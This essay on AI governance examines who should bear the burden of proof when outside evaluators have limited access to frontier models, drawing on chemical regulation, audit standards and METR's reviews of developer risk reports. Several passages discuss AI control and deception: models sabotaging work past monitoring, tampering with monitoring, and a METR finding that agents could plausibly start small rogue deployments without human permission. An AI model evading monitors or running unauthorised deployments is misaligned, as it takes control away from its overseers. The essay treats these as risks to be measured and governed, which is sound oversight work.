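Suppose that releasing a safe model brings a benefit of 1 and releasing a dangerous one does harm of 99. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, release has an expected value of (1 − p) − 99p, or 1 − 100p, so it makes sense only if p is below 1%. Now suppose an evaluator with limited access can say only that p is between 0.1% and 5%. The expected value of release is then 0.9 at the low end of that range and −4 at the high end.

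The evidence fits a p of 0.1% as well as it fits a p above 1%, so neither the regulator nor the developer can show which side of 1% p is on. Whether the model is released therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must show that p exceeds 1%, the developer will release the model, but if the developer must show that p is below 1%, the model will stay in the laboratory.

A regulator could try to avoid the problem by deciding how likely each end of the range is. With even odds between 0.1% and 5%, p averages 2.55% and release has an expected value of −1.55. Release has a positive expected value only if the regulator gives the 5% figure less than about an 18% chance. So when the possible harm is this large, a regulator who only weighs harms and benefits will often act as if the developer bore the burden of proof. But the company will dispute the regulator's odds, and with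 limited access neither side can defend its figure well, so the decision will depend on a rule about who loses in case of doubt.

### The case for shifting it, and the objections

People who want developers to bear the burden of proof often point out that developers control the evidence. The developer trained the model, keeps the logs and can run a missing test far more easily than an outsider. That is a good reason to make it produce evidence, but it doesn't settle who should lose if the question is still open after the developer has handed everything over. A developer can fairly bear the consequences of doubt that it could remove with reasonable effort, such as doubt that remains because it won't share what it has. A regulator needs a further argument to make it bear the consequences of other doubt, such as doubt that remains because nobody knows how to test for the danger.

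Developers are right that some of their secrets are legitimate, but this mostly limits who may read a document and where. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. A developer that refuses such an arrangement needs a stronger reason than confidentiality.

The argument for shifting the burden of persuasion as well is that one mistake does far more harm than the other. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) holds that developers must establish that their technology is safe, both at release and for as long as it operates. A developer need not prove absolute safety to meet this burden. In the example above, it has to show only that the danger is below 1%. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a similar duty to present evidence that a developer's activities keep risks below thresholds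 set by a regulator. The burden can therefore be met despite the usual objection that nobody can prove a system absolutely safe, and *AI Risk Skepticism* itself concedes that complete proof is unlikely in some domains.

The objection has more force when no available evidence could show that a system meets the threshold. Black-box testing, for example, cannot show that a failure rate is as low as one in a billion. *Taking control* (2023) would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless developers provide affirmative evidence of safety, but acknowledges that experts do not know how to provide it. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. If developers cannot show that they meet the threshold, shifting the burden of persuasion to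 them amounts to a ban. Some supporters would welcome a ban, but they should then defend it as one, including its drawbacks.

Shifting the burden of proof to the developer can delay the release of safe models. People who would have benefited from those models lose by waiting, and they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

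A regulator can compare the benefit lost to a short delay with the value of what an inspection would reveal. Suppose the evaluator gives the 5% figure only a 10% chance of being right, which makes releasing now worth 0.41. If an inspection would show which figure is right, waiting is better unless the delay destroys more than about 44% of the model's benefit. A four-week delay would destroy about 8% if the model has a useful life of one year. The developer may lose more than that if a rival releases first, but its customers could use the rival's model.

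Shifting the burden also rewards openness. If a developer can release a model while its safety is in doubt, it does best to skip the tests it expects to fail and say little about the others. It has a reason to run the tests and show the results if doubt blocks release instead. Sceptical customers could create the same incentive without a law, but only under conditions that rarely hold for frontier AI.

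Developers may worry that demands for access will never end, since an evaluator who has read the logs can ask for the training data next. A regulator can reduce this problem by naming its questions in advance and stopping when no further evidence could change its decision. Once the range in the example has narrowed to between 0.1% and 0.8%, more access might still be interesting, but release no longer depends on it. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's current edition, already sets some limits by requiring a request for access to a model to state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline.

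A regulator that can stop a release by calling the evidence insufficient could also easily abuse that power against a company it dislikes, because it does not have to show that the company did anything wrong. LawAI, a legal research institute, has criticised the use of "potentially legally questionable authorities" against an AI company in the United States. The laws used were not designed for frontier AI, and the company got no due process. LawAI recommends legislation, and a good law would require written reasons, set deadlines and give companies a right of appeal. These safeguards matter more when the developer bears the burden of persuasion, because the regulator then has less to prove.

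The burden of proof can also be harder for small developers to meet. A large company can spread the cost of a safety team over many customers, while a small one may not be able to afford to produce the evidence. The usual solution is to exempt developers below certain thresholds. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic proposed in June that mandatory testing apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. These thresholds would spare small developers, but they would also miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

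Developers of open-weight models give anyone white-box access by publishing the weights, so the complaint about secrecy is weaker in their case, though they may still withhold training data and internal tests. But they cannot withdraw a model after people have copied it, or add a filter that users cannot remove, so the argument for demanding evidence before release is stronger.

### Positions in between

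A regulator can shift the burden of production alone. The developer must then run the agreed tests and hand over the results, and the regulator must still show that the model is too dangerous. The developer does not have to prove that the model is safe, and it has a list of tests that it can complete. But if the evidence is consistent with a risk anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the developer is allowed to release the model.

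A rebuttable presumption, such as the one in the AI Act, goes further because it treats something as true until the other side disproves it. *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and the Act then classifies it as posing systemic risk, which brings additional duties. Under *Article 52*, the developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the classification stands unless the developer demonstrates this. The developer bears the burden of persuasion, but a mistaken classification only adds duties and does not remove its right to sell the model.

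Regulators could attach presumptions to missing evidence. For example, if a developer withheld its tests of whether a model can attack computer systems, the regulator could presume that it can until the developer produced them. The regulator would use this presumption to make decisions, not to estimate how dangerous the model is, because a refusal to share the tests may be weak evidence of danger.

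Some evaluators and developers apply the same idea even when nobody has refused access. They assume that a model has a dangerous ability unless tests show that it does not. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. If the assumption was wrong, the safeguards added some unnecessary security and made the model refuse some harmless biology questions. The approach works less well for an ability to deceive overseers, because no filter reliably protects against it.

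How much evidence to require can also depend on the stakes. If the harm would be k times as large as the benefit, release makes sense when the probability of harm is below 1/(1 + k). The same uncertain estimate can therefore lead to different decisions for different values of k.

| Harm compared with benefit | Release makes sense below | Decision if the estimate is 0.1% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | Release, since more access would not change the answer |
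| 99 times | 1% | Depends on who bears the burden of persuasion |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% | Do not release without better evidence |

The access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose follow a similar logic. But the evaluator may need access to find out how much more capable a new model is than earlier ones. A regulator could instead base its demands on things outsiders can observe, such as computing power, and lower them if the developer shows that less is enough.

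These positions can be combined. Missing access by itself justifies shifting the burden of production to the developer and holding against it any doubt it chose not to remove. The burden of persuasion should shift because of the size of the possible harm, an argument that applies equally to a developer that has shared everything.

### Safety cases and the objection to evaluations

A developer that bears either burden needs a way to present its evidence. Many proposals recommend a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024) notes that earlier calls for evidence of safety were vague about what it should contain, and explains how a developer could build a safety case for catastrophic risks. The evidence can also concern the company, and *Affirmative safety* would count its information security, safety culture and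 ability to respond to an emergency.

Safety cases help evaluators with limited access because they tie each claim to its support. Suppose a developer argues that its model will not sabotage its work because monitoring would catch any attempt. An evaluator who cannot read the monitoring logs can say exactly which step of the argument is unchecked and what remains if that step fails, which would be much harder with a long list of test scores.

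*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers begin by spelling out the arguments implicit in their existing reports, share the results with governments and commit not to deploy future systems until a safety case has passed internal review. Internal review alone changes little about the burden of persuasion, because the company is judging its own case. The burden means little unless someone outside the company can reject the case.

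It is also harder to show that a general-purpose model is safe than a single-purpose machine. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make developers responsible for demonstrating safety, but says that a safety case may not be straightforward when many capabilities interact. It also says the approach is likely to encourage phased release. Releasing in phases would ease the burden of proof, because a first release to a few hundred vetted users can do less harm than a public one and so needs less evidence.

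Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, object to all outside evaluations. They argue that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong party by assuming that companies may continue until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, so in the campaigners' view companies should have to show that their research will not. They add that evaluators admit they cannot establish safety, depend on the companies for access, and draw money and talent away from efforts to pass binding laws.

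*Taking control* makes a narrower version of the argument. It claims that companies' own scaling policies reverse the burden of proof if they rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, because such policies let development continue until a dangerous capability appears.

The campaigners are right to object to one common use of evaluations, in which a company treats "we found nothing dangerous" as permission to release. The public then bears the risk of everything the test missed, and a short black-box test can miss a lot. But the fault lies in how the result is used, since a regulator could take the same test and refuse release unless it gave strong evidence of safety. The regulator would need people who know how to run such tests, so the existence of evaluators may make a strict law easier to pass. It is hard to check whether evaluators have drawn effort away from legislation, because nobody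 knows what their staff and funders would have done otherwise. In most legal systems an activity is lawful until the legislature restricts it, so those who want to shift the burden have to persuade legislators first.

### Two chemical laws

Chemical regulation offers a rough comparison for placing the burden of proof on the regulator or the company. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left most of it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). About 62,000 chemicals already in commerce could stay there without new tests. Before the EPA could require a company to test one of them, it generally had to show that existing data were insufficient and that either the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or people were exposed to a lot of it. The agency therefore often needed evidence of risk before it could order tests to assess that risk.

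Companies had to notify the EPA 90 days before they made a new chemical, but they did not have to test it. Only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. If the agency did not act within the 90 days, the company could go ahead. By 2005 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the chemicals that were already on the market when its reviews began, and had restricted five.

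The burden of persuasion hindered the regulation of asbestos even though the EPA had plenty of evidence that asbestos kills people. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the agency banned most products that contained it. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk, a problem that more data about the danger would not have solved. Congress changed the law in 2016 so that the EPA can order tests more easily and must decide on a new chemical before the company may make it. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still imported.

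The European Union adopted a different rule in its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007 under the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and larger quantities require more data. By the last main deadline in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, shifted the duty to produce evidence onto companies much more than the duty to prove the case. Authorities must still show an unacceptable risk to restrict a registered chemical. Companies have to prove their case only for substances on an official list of especially worrying ones, where they must apply for permission and show either that they control the risk or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists.

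The registration files were often poor. The European Chemicals Agency found important information missing from most of the files it examined closely, though it chose many of them because it expected gaps. For years it had to check only 5% of the files, until the EU raised the share to 20%. Companies could usually keep selling a substance while the agency asked for the missing data, so the law was weaker than its slogan suggested. An AI law that merely required developers to file a safety case could have the same result.

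The comparison is not an experiment, and the amount of data and the number of restrictions do not measure how many people either law protected. Chemists also had standard tests for toxicity, whereas evaluators have no standard test for whether a model will deceive its overseers. Still, companies produced much more evidence when they could not sell without it, which fits their incentives.

### Where AI rules put the burden in December 2026

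Most current AI rules require developers to produce something, but few require them to prove that a model is safe before release. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027.

| Rule or proposal | What the developer must produce | Who loses if safety remains in doubt | Penalty or other sanction |
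|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, information and model access on request | Mostly the regulator | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; market restrictions |
| SB 53 | Published safety framework, risk assessments, incident reports | The state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | The state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
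| US framework of June 2026 | Whatever the developer volunteers | The government | None of its own |
| Amodei's proposals of November 2026 | Risk assessments, incident reports, access for testers | Depends on the provision | Government may block release or training |

The European Union has the strongest powers to demand access. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to general-purpose models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

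Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This keeps the developer from learning which tests to prepare for, but it also makes misuse harder for the developer to detect. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission cannot automatically demand everything.

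The Commission's powers go well beyond the Code of Practice. The Code doesn't define "appropriate" access, so a developer that gave its outside evaluators too little could argue that it had complied. When the Commission evaluates a model itself, it specifies the access it needs.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access, ignores a request for information or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. It does not have to show that the model is dangerous. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A very rich developer might accept that fine to keep a damaging report secret, but a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

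The burden of persuasion still rests mostly on the Commission, since developers need no approval before release. However, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers of systemic-risk models must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means if they follow neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears sufficient at first sight. It must also point to a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. A refusal of access might count as the infringement, but it would not establish the risk on its own.

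A regulator that bears the burden of proof also needs enough staff to meet it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported the size of the EU's evaluation unit just before its powers began. The same problem arises in an American proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release under this proposal, and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The EPA's 90-day limit for new chemicals had the same effect. If a rule instead held the model back until the evaluation was finished, a slow regulator would hurt the developer, so the rule would need a different remedy for delay.

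American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their methods for handling catastrophic risks and the results of their assessments, and to report major incidents. The group argues that transparency alone is not enough. SB 53 gives the state no power to enter a company and test its model, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the developers with the heaviest duties, which each earn over $500 million a year.

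The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version legislators later agreed with the governor dropped this ban and moved closer to SB 53. Even the original would have required the state to prove that the risk was unreasonable.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory. Congress has not passed a law, but *Congress moves at tech pace* records the introduction of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, says the bill would have licensed private organisations judge whether each very large developer has an adequate framework for reducing catastrophic risk.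 The developer would have to convince one of these organisations that its precautions are adequate, which is easier than showing that a particular model is safe.

Amodei's proposals differ in where they put the burden of persuasion. In June he compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet high safety standards. A developer would presumably have to show that its model met them. In November he proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, and even internal training, that "present an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). On a natural reading, the government would have to find such a risk before it could block anything. He also asked for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary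 and secretive decisions.

Another of the November proposals would move the burden of proof back towards the developer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Amodei would have a qualified agency block models that reach certain capability thresholds without safety and security to match. A developer whose model crossed a threshold would need to show that its safeguards were good enough. Parekh considers the plan close to requiring a licence to train.

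Amodei also says that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Claimants in such lawsuits normally have to prove that the company was careless, so this kind of liability does little to shift the burden of persuasion. But they can usually demand documents that the company never showed an evaluator.

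## How should a conclusion reached with limited access be worded?

The evaluator has to write a conclusion for readers who know even less about the missing evidence than the evaluator does. Financial auditors have the same problem when they report on a company's accounts to shareholders and lenders who cannot inspect its books. Their profession has fixed wordings for cases where evidence is missing.

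### Four kinds of audit opinion

An auditor who has enough evidence and finds no important error gives an unmodified opinion, which means the accounts are fair. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, sets the rules for other cases. The wording depends on whether the auditor found an error or could not get the evidence, and on how far the effects could spread. An effect is material if knowing of it could change a reader's conclusion. It is pervasive if, for example, it reaches beyond particular items in the accounts or touches a large part of them.

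| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor calls the accounts fair "except for" a stated matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor says the accounts are not fair, and in a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion. Missing evidence alone never leads to an adverse opinion.

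The auditor must put the qualification in the opinion itself and explain why the evidence was missing. The IAASB rules out the phrase "subject to" because it is not clear or forceful enough. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them, but must still describe any other serious problems found.

These rules apply fairly well to AI. If a developer withholds its biology tests, an evaluator may be able to reach a conclusion on everything except biological misuse. If the developer won't say whether training suppressed the model's abilities, every low score is in doubt, and a disclaimer is more honest than a conclusion with exceptions. The evaluator should still report any dangerous reply from the model.

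### When the company restricts the auditor

Suppose managers stop an auditor from watching staff count the goods in a warehouse. The auditor must ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor normally tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If another procedure provides it, the opinion needs no qualification. If none does and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where the law and the circumstances allow it, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. The restriction may also make the auditor more suspicious of fraud.

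Sometimes the company announces the restriction before the work starts. IAASA's *ISA 210* (2026), the Irish edition of the standard on accepting audits, forbids an auditor to accept the job as an audit if the restriction would lead to a disclaimer, unless the law requires the auditor to accept. ICAEW's *Agreeing the terms of audit engagements*, guidance from an English accountants' institute, says the auditor should decline.

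An AI evaluator has less to gain than a company auditor by refusing a job with limited access. Many companies need an audit by law, but in most places a developer can release a model without an outside evaluation, so a refusal may have little effect on the developer and leave the public without one. The Irish rule leaves room for a compromise, since it forbids taking the job *as an audit*. An evaluator can run a restricted test and call it that, much as METR warned readers not to treat its work on GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight. But if the developer wants to advertise the result as an audit, or won't let the evaluator mention the restriction, the evaluator should refuse.

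### Reasonable and limited assurance

The IAASB standard *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) distinguishes two levels of assurance about things other than past accounts. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states positively that the company's statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes in negative form that nothing came to light to suggest the statement is materially wrong. The practitioner must add that this assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

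A negative conclusion, such as "Testers found no evidence that the model can plan a cyberattack," needs far less support than a positive one, such as "The model cannot plan a cyberattack." Someone writing a press release can easily turn the first into the second.

Limited assurance is a smaller job, but the evaluator still needs all the evidence for that job, and the developer isn't excused for withholding any of it. If an evaluator agrees to a one-week test and the developer withholds important evidence the test needs, the evaluator must qualify even the limited conclusion or decline to give one. The evaluator also may not agree to change the terms partway through without a reasonable justification, and even after a justified change, may not disregard evidence obtained before it. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid a bad result by narrowing the job.

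### Assurance levels for AI

Brundage and colleagues adapt these ideas in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The AALs describe how much confidence an audit supports, unlike the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose.

| Level | Time and access | Example of what auditors could conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, chain of thought, output probabilities, a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
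| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access, training data, authority to examine anything | The company did no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
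| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The AAL-1 example uses the negative wording of limited assurance. From AAL-2 upwards, the auditors make positive statements about what the company did. They do not state in any of the four examples that a model is safe.

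Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

A level summarises a whole audit, so it can hide a particular gap. Auditors who spent months at a company and saw nearly everything might still describe their work as AAL-2 if the company had withheld one important log. They would also need an "except for" statement that identifies the missing log.

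### METR's three ratings

Since October 2025, METR has rated the main claims in a developer's risk report on three separate scales, which it defined in its first such review, of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report. Adequacy of information measures whether the developer explains its evidence clearly, without ambiguities that it could easily resolve by sharing more. Analytical rigour measures whether the reasoning supports the claim. Agreement measures whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

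On the first two scales, METR grades a claim "sufficient" if it finds at most minor issues. The next grade means an issue creates real uncertainty but doesn't overturn the report's key conclusion, and the worst means an issue makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it.

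Anthropic's main evidence was its survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not establish a very low risk. The survey questions also referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards low answers.

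Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five employees it had questioned again never directly answered. So only four had changed their answers, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR classed this as a significant issue with the adequacy of the information. Anthropic was expected to correct the wording, so METR also published an updated review that took the correction into account.

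| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information, after the expected correction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

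The correction improved the information rating but not the other two, because describing a weak survey accurately doesn't make it stronger. A hurried reader could easily mistake "sufficient" information for sufficient evidence. METR was uncertain about the second claim because AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the direction.

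METR agreed with the overall conclusion largely because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and because there were no credible reports that it had done so after months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new model would not have that record of public use, so the same argument from the developer might not be enough. METR limited its verdict to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and noted that the verdict did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

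METR's severity grades are less clear. It classed none of the issues as critical, but said it would likely have classed some that way if it had lacked the outside evidence and Anthropic had not supplied enough to replace it. A grade that depends on what the reviewer knows from elsewhere is a poor measure of the quality of the developer's case. Two grades would help, one based on the developer's evidence alone and one based on all the available evidence.

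### What a conclusion should contain

A conclusion should first state the exact claim, including the danger and the model version it covers, and then the access and time the evaluator had, with dates. METR puts its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March 2026, at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report*, next to a statement on redactions. Dates matter more as models change faster. The blogger thezvi says a one-month gap between the period a risk report covers and its publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

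The evaluator should also list the assumptions it took on trust, such as answers to an assurance checklist. It should list anything it requested but did not receive, with the developer's reason, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether the developer refused or the evaluator never asked. The evaluator should also state what would change its verdict. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true.

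Published AI test results often lack even basic details. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Most of the results were ordinary benchmark scores, but outsiders also need the settings to check a safety test.

Here is an invented finding in a misleading form:

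> Independent experts have confirmed that the model is safe and cannot help anyone make a biological weapon.

The same evaluation could support this conclusion:

> Between 5 and 16 October 2026, the evaluator sent the release version of the model 2,000 different requests for help with growing dangerous viruses and found no harmful answers. If real requests resemble these, the model probably gives harmful answers to fewer than 1.5 in 1,000 of them (95% confidence). The evaluator had black-box access and relied on the developer's statement that customers will get the same model and filters. It asked to fine-tune the model and to read the internal biology tests on the developer's premises, but the developer refused both requests, citing security. The conclusion therefore does not cover attackers who can fine-tune the model or any weakness that only the internal tests revealed. One harmful answer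 confirmed by a biologist would show that the model can give such help. Any change to the model or its filters would require new tests.

The short version replaces "found no harmful answers" with "cannot" and presents a test of one danger as a verdict on safety. It also leaves out both refusals. A reader of the longer version can ask why security prevented the evaluator from reading a document on the developer's own premises.

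### The objection that caveats make reports useless

A page of caveats may be of little help to an official who has to decide on a release by Friday. If every report carries the same caveats, readers learn to skip them, and the developer will quote only the first sentence anyway. Evaluators also have a selfish reason to add caveats, because nobody can blame them for a conclusion they hedged completely.

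Graded wordings partly answer this objection, since a regulator can decide in advance what follows from each. It could allow release after an unmodified conclusion and block it after an adverse one. After a qualified conclusion, it could allow release with extra safeguards against the danger the evaluator could not assess, and it could treat a disclaimer as no evaluation. The official would then need to read only the grade and the exception, while specialists could check the rest. Reuel and colleagues similarly offer separate views of the same results for researchers and policy readers.

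METR's ratings can also help identify what to fix. The developer should disclose more if the information is inadequate and run a better study if the reasoning is weak. In the May review, METR saw no reason for alarm about Opus 4.6, but it recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

But grades work only if evaluators apply them consistently, and AI evaluators have no agreed test for when a gap is pervasive. One evaluator might qualify a conclusion that another would disclaim, and an evaluator who depends on the developer's goodwill has a reason to choose the milder wording.

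Evaluators with more access can drop some caveats. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that deep access and broad analysis let the *Frontier Risk Report* state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. An official could therefore ask each company how often it investigates and when it last practised a shutdown.

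## How can confidential findings be reported to people who cannot see them?

METR could leave many caveats out of its *Frontier Risk Report* because it had read private records from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its readers have not seen those records, so they have to trust a conclusion whose evidence they cannot check. The companies METR was judging also decide which evidence stays hidden.

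Much of what outsiders know about the inside of AI companies comes from reports of confidential findings, so dismissing them all would lose that knowledge. Readers cannot tell from a redaction whether it hides a legitimate trade secret or an embarrassing test result, so they need to hear from someone who has read the redacted text.

A developer can remove material from its own risk report before publishing it, and often from the evaluator's review of that report too. Cuts to the review are more worrying because they can remove the evaluator's criticism.

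### Four tests for a redaction

In 2025 Anthropic gave METR the full text of its pilot sabotage report along with the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the differences. METR judged the cuts by four criteria, which it used again in March 2026 for the report on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Question | Pilot report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the developer remove, and how much? | Small cuts about data filtering, training methods, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
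| Justification | Does the evaluator agree with the published reasons? | Yes | Broadly, but two labels were imprecise |
| Balance | Do the cuts strike a fair balance between the developer's interests and the public's? | Yes, since disclosure would have helped little or done harm | Yes, though part of one passage could have been public at little cost |
| Materiality | Do the cuts bear on the evaluator's disagreements with the report? | Two items mattered to METR's assessment | Little influence on METR's conclusions |

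Anthropic marked each cut in the pilot report where it occurred, and METR confirmed this. Readers could therefore see which arguments had text missing and did not have to wonder whether the rest had unmarked cuts.

Checking a developer's reasons for its redactions matters because only someone who has read a redacted passage can tell whether the reason given is true. For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four of its five redactions. METR found that one of those four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The mistake was harmless, but a developer whose reasons nobody checks could hide a bad test result by calling it intellectual property.

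METR's materiality test covers only its disagreements with the developer. That is too narrow, because hidden evidence that leads an evaluator to agree matters just as much to readers who cannot see it. METR went further than the test requires and said that two redacted items in the pilot report were material to its assessment: an estimate of the increase in effective training compute from an earlier model to Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.1 was also low, so readers have to take that part of the verdict on trust.

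METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the confidential information for the public. The final report describes the kind of evidence Anthropic shared but omits the estimate itself. METR thought this was appropriate. Readers at least know what to ask for if a later evaluator gets the same access.

### What the four tests miss

The tests apply only to text that a developer wrote and then removed. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published what it had told METR in private messages about Opus 4.6. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which had no redactions to comment on, but noted that the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and the staff survey.

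METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, but it said that Anthropic's summaries of the survey and the monitoring generally matched what METR had learned in correspondence. This comparison is a useful fifth check because it covers evidence that never appeared in a draft. Without it, a developer could pass the other four checks by leaving everything sensitive out of the first version.

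The tests can also miss a change of wording. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, but did not say how close its private estimate was to two. Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording had some support. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator who has both versions should compare how strongly each states its claims, as well as check what is missing.

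### A private report, then a public one

METR used a different procedure for the *Frontier Risk Report*, which it published in May 2026. It wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report. They received a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

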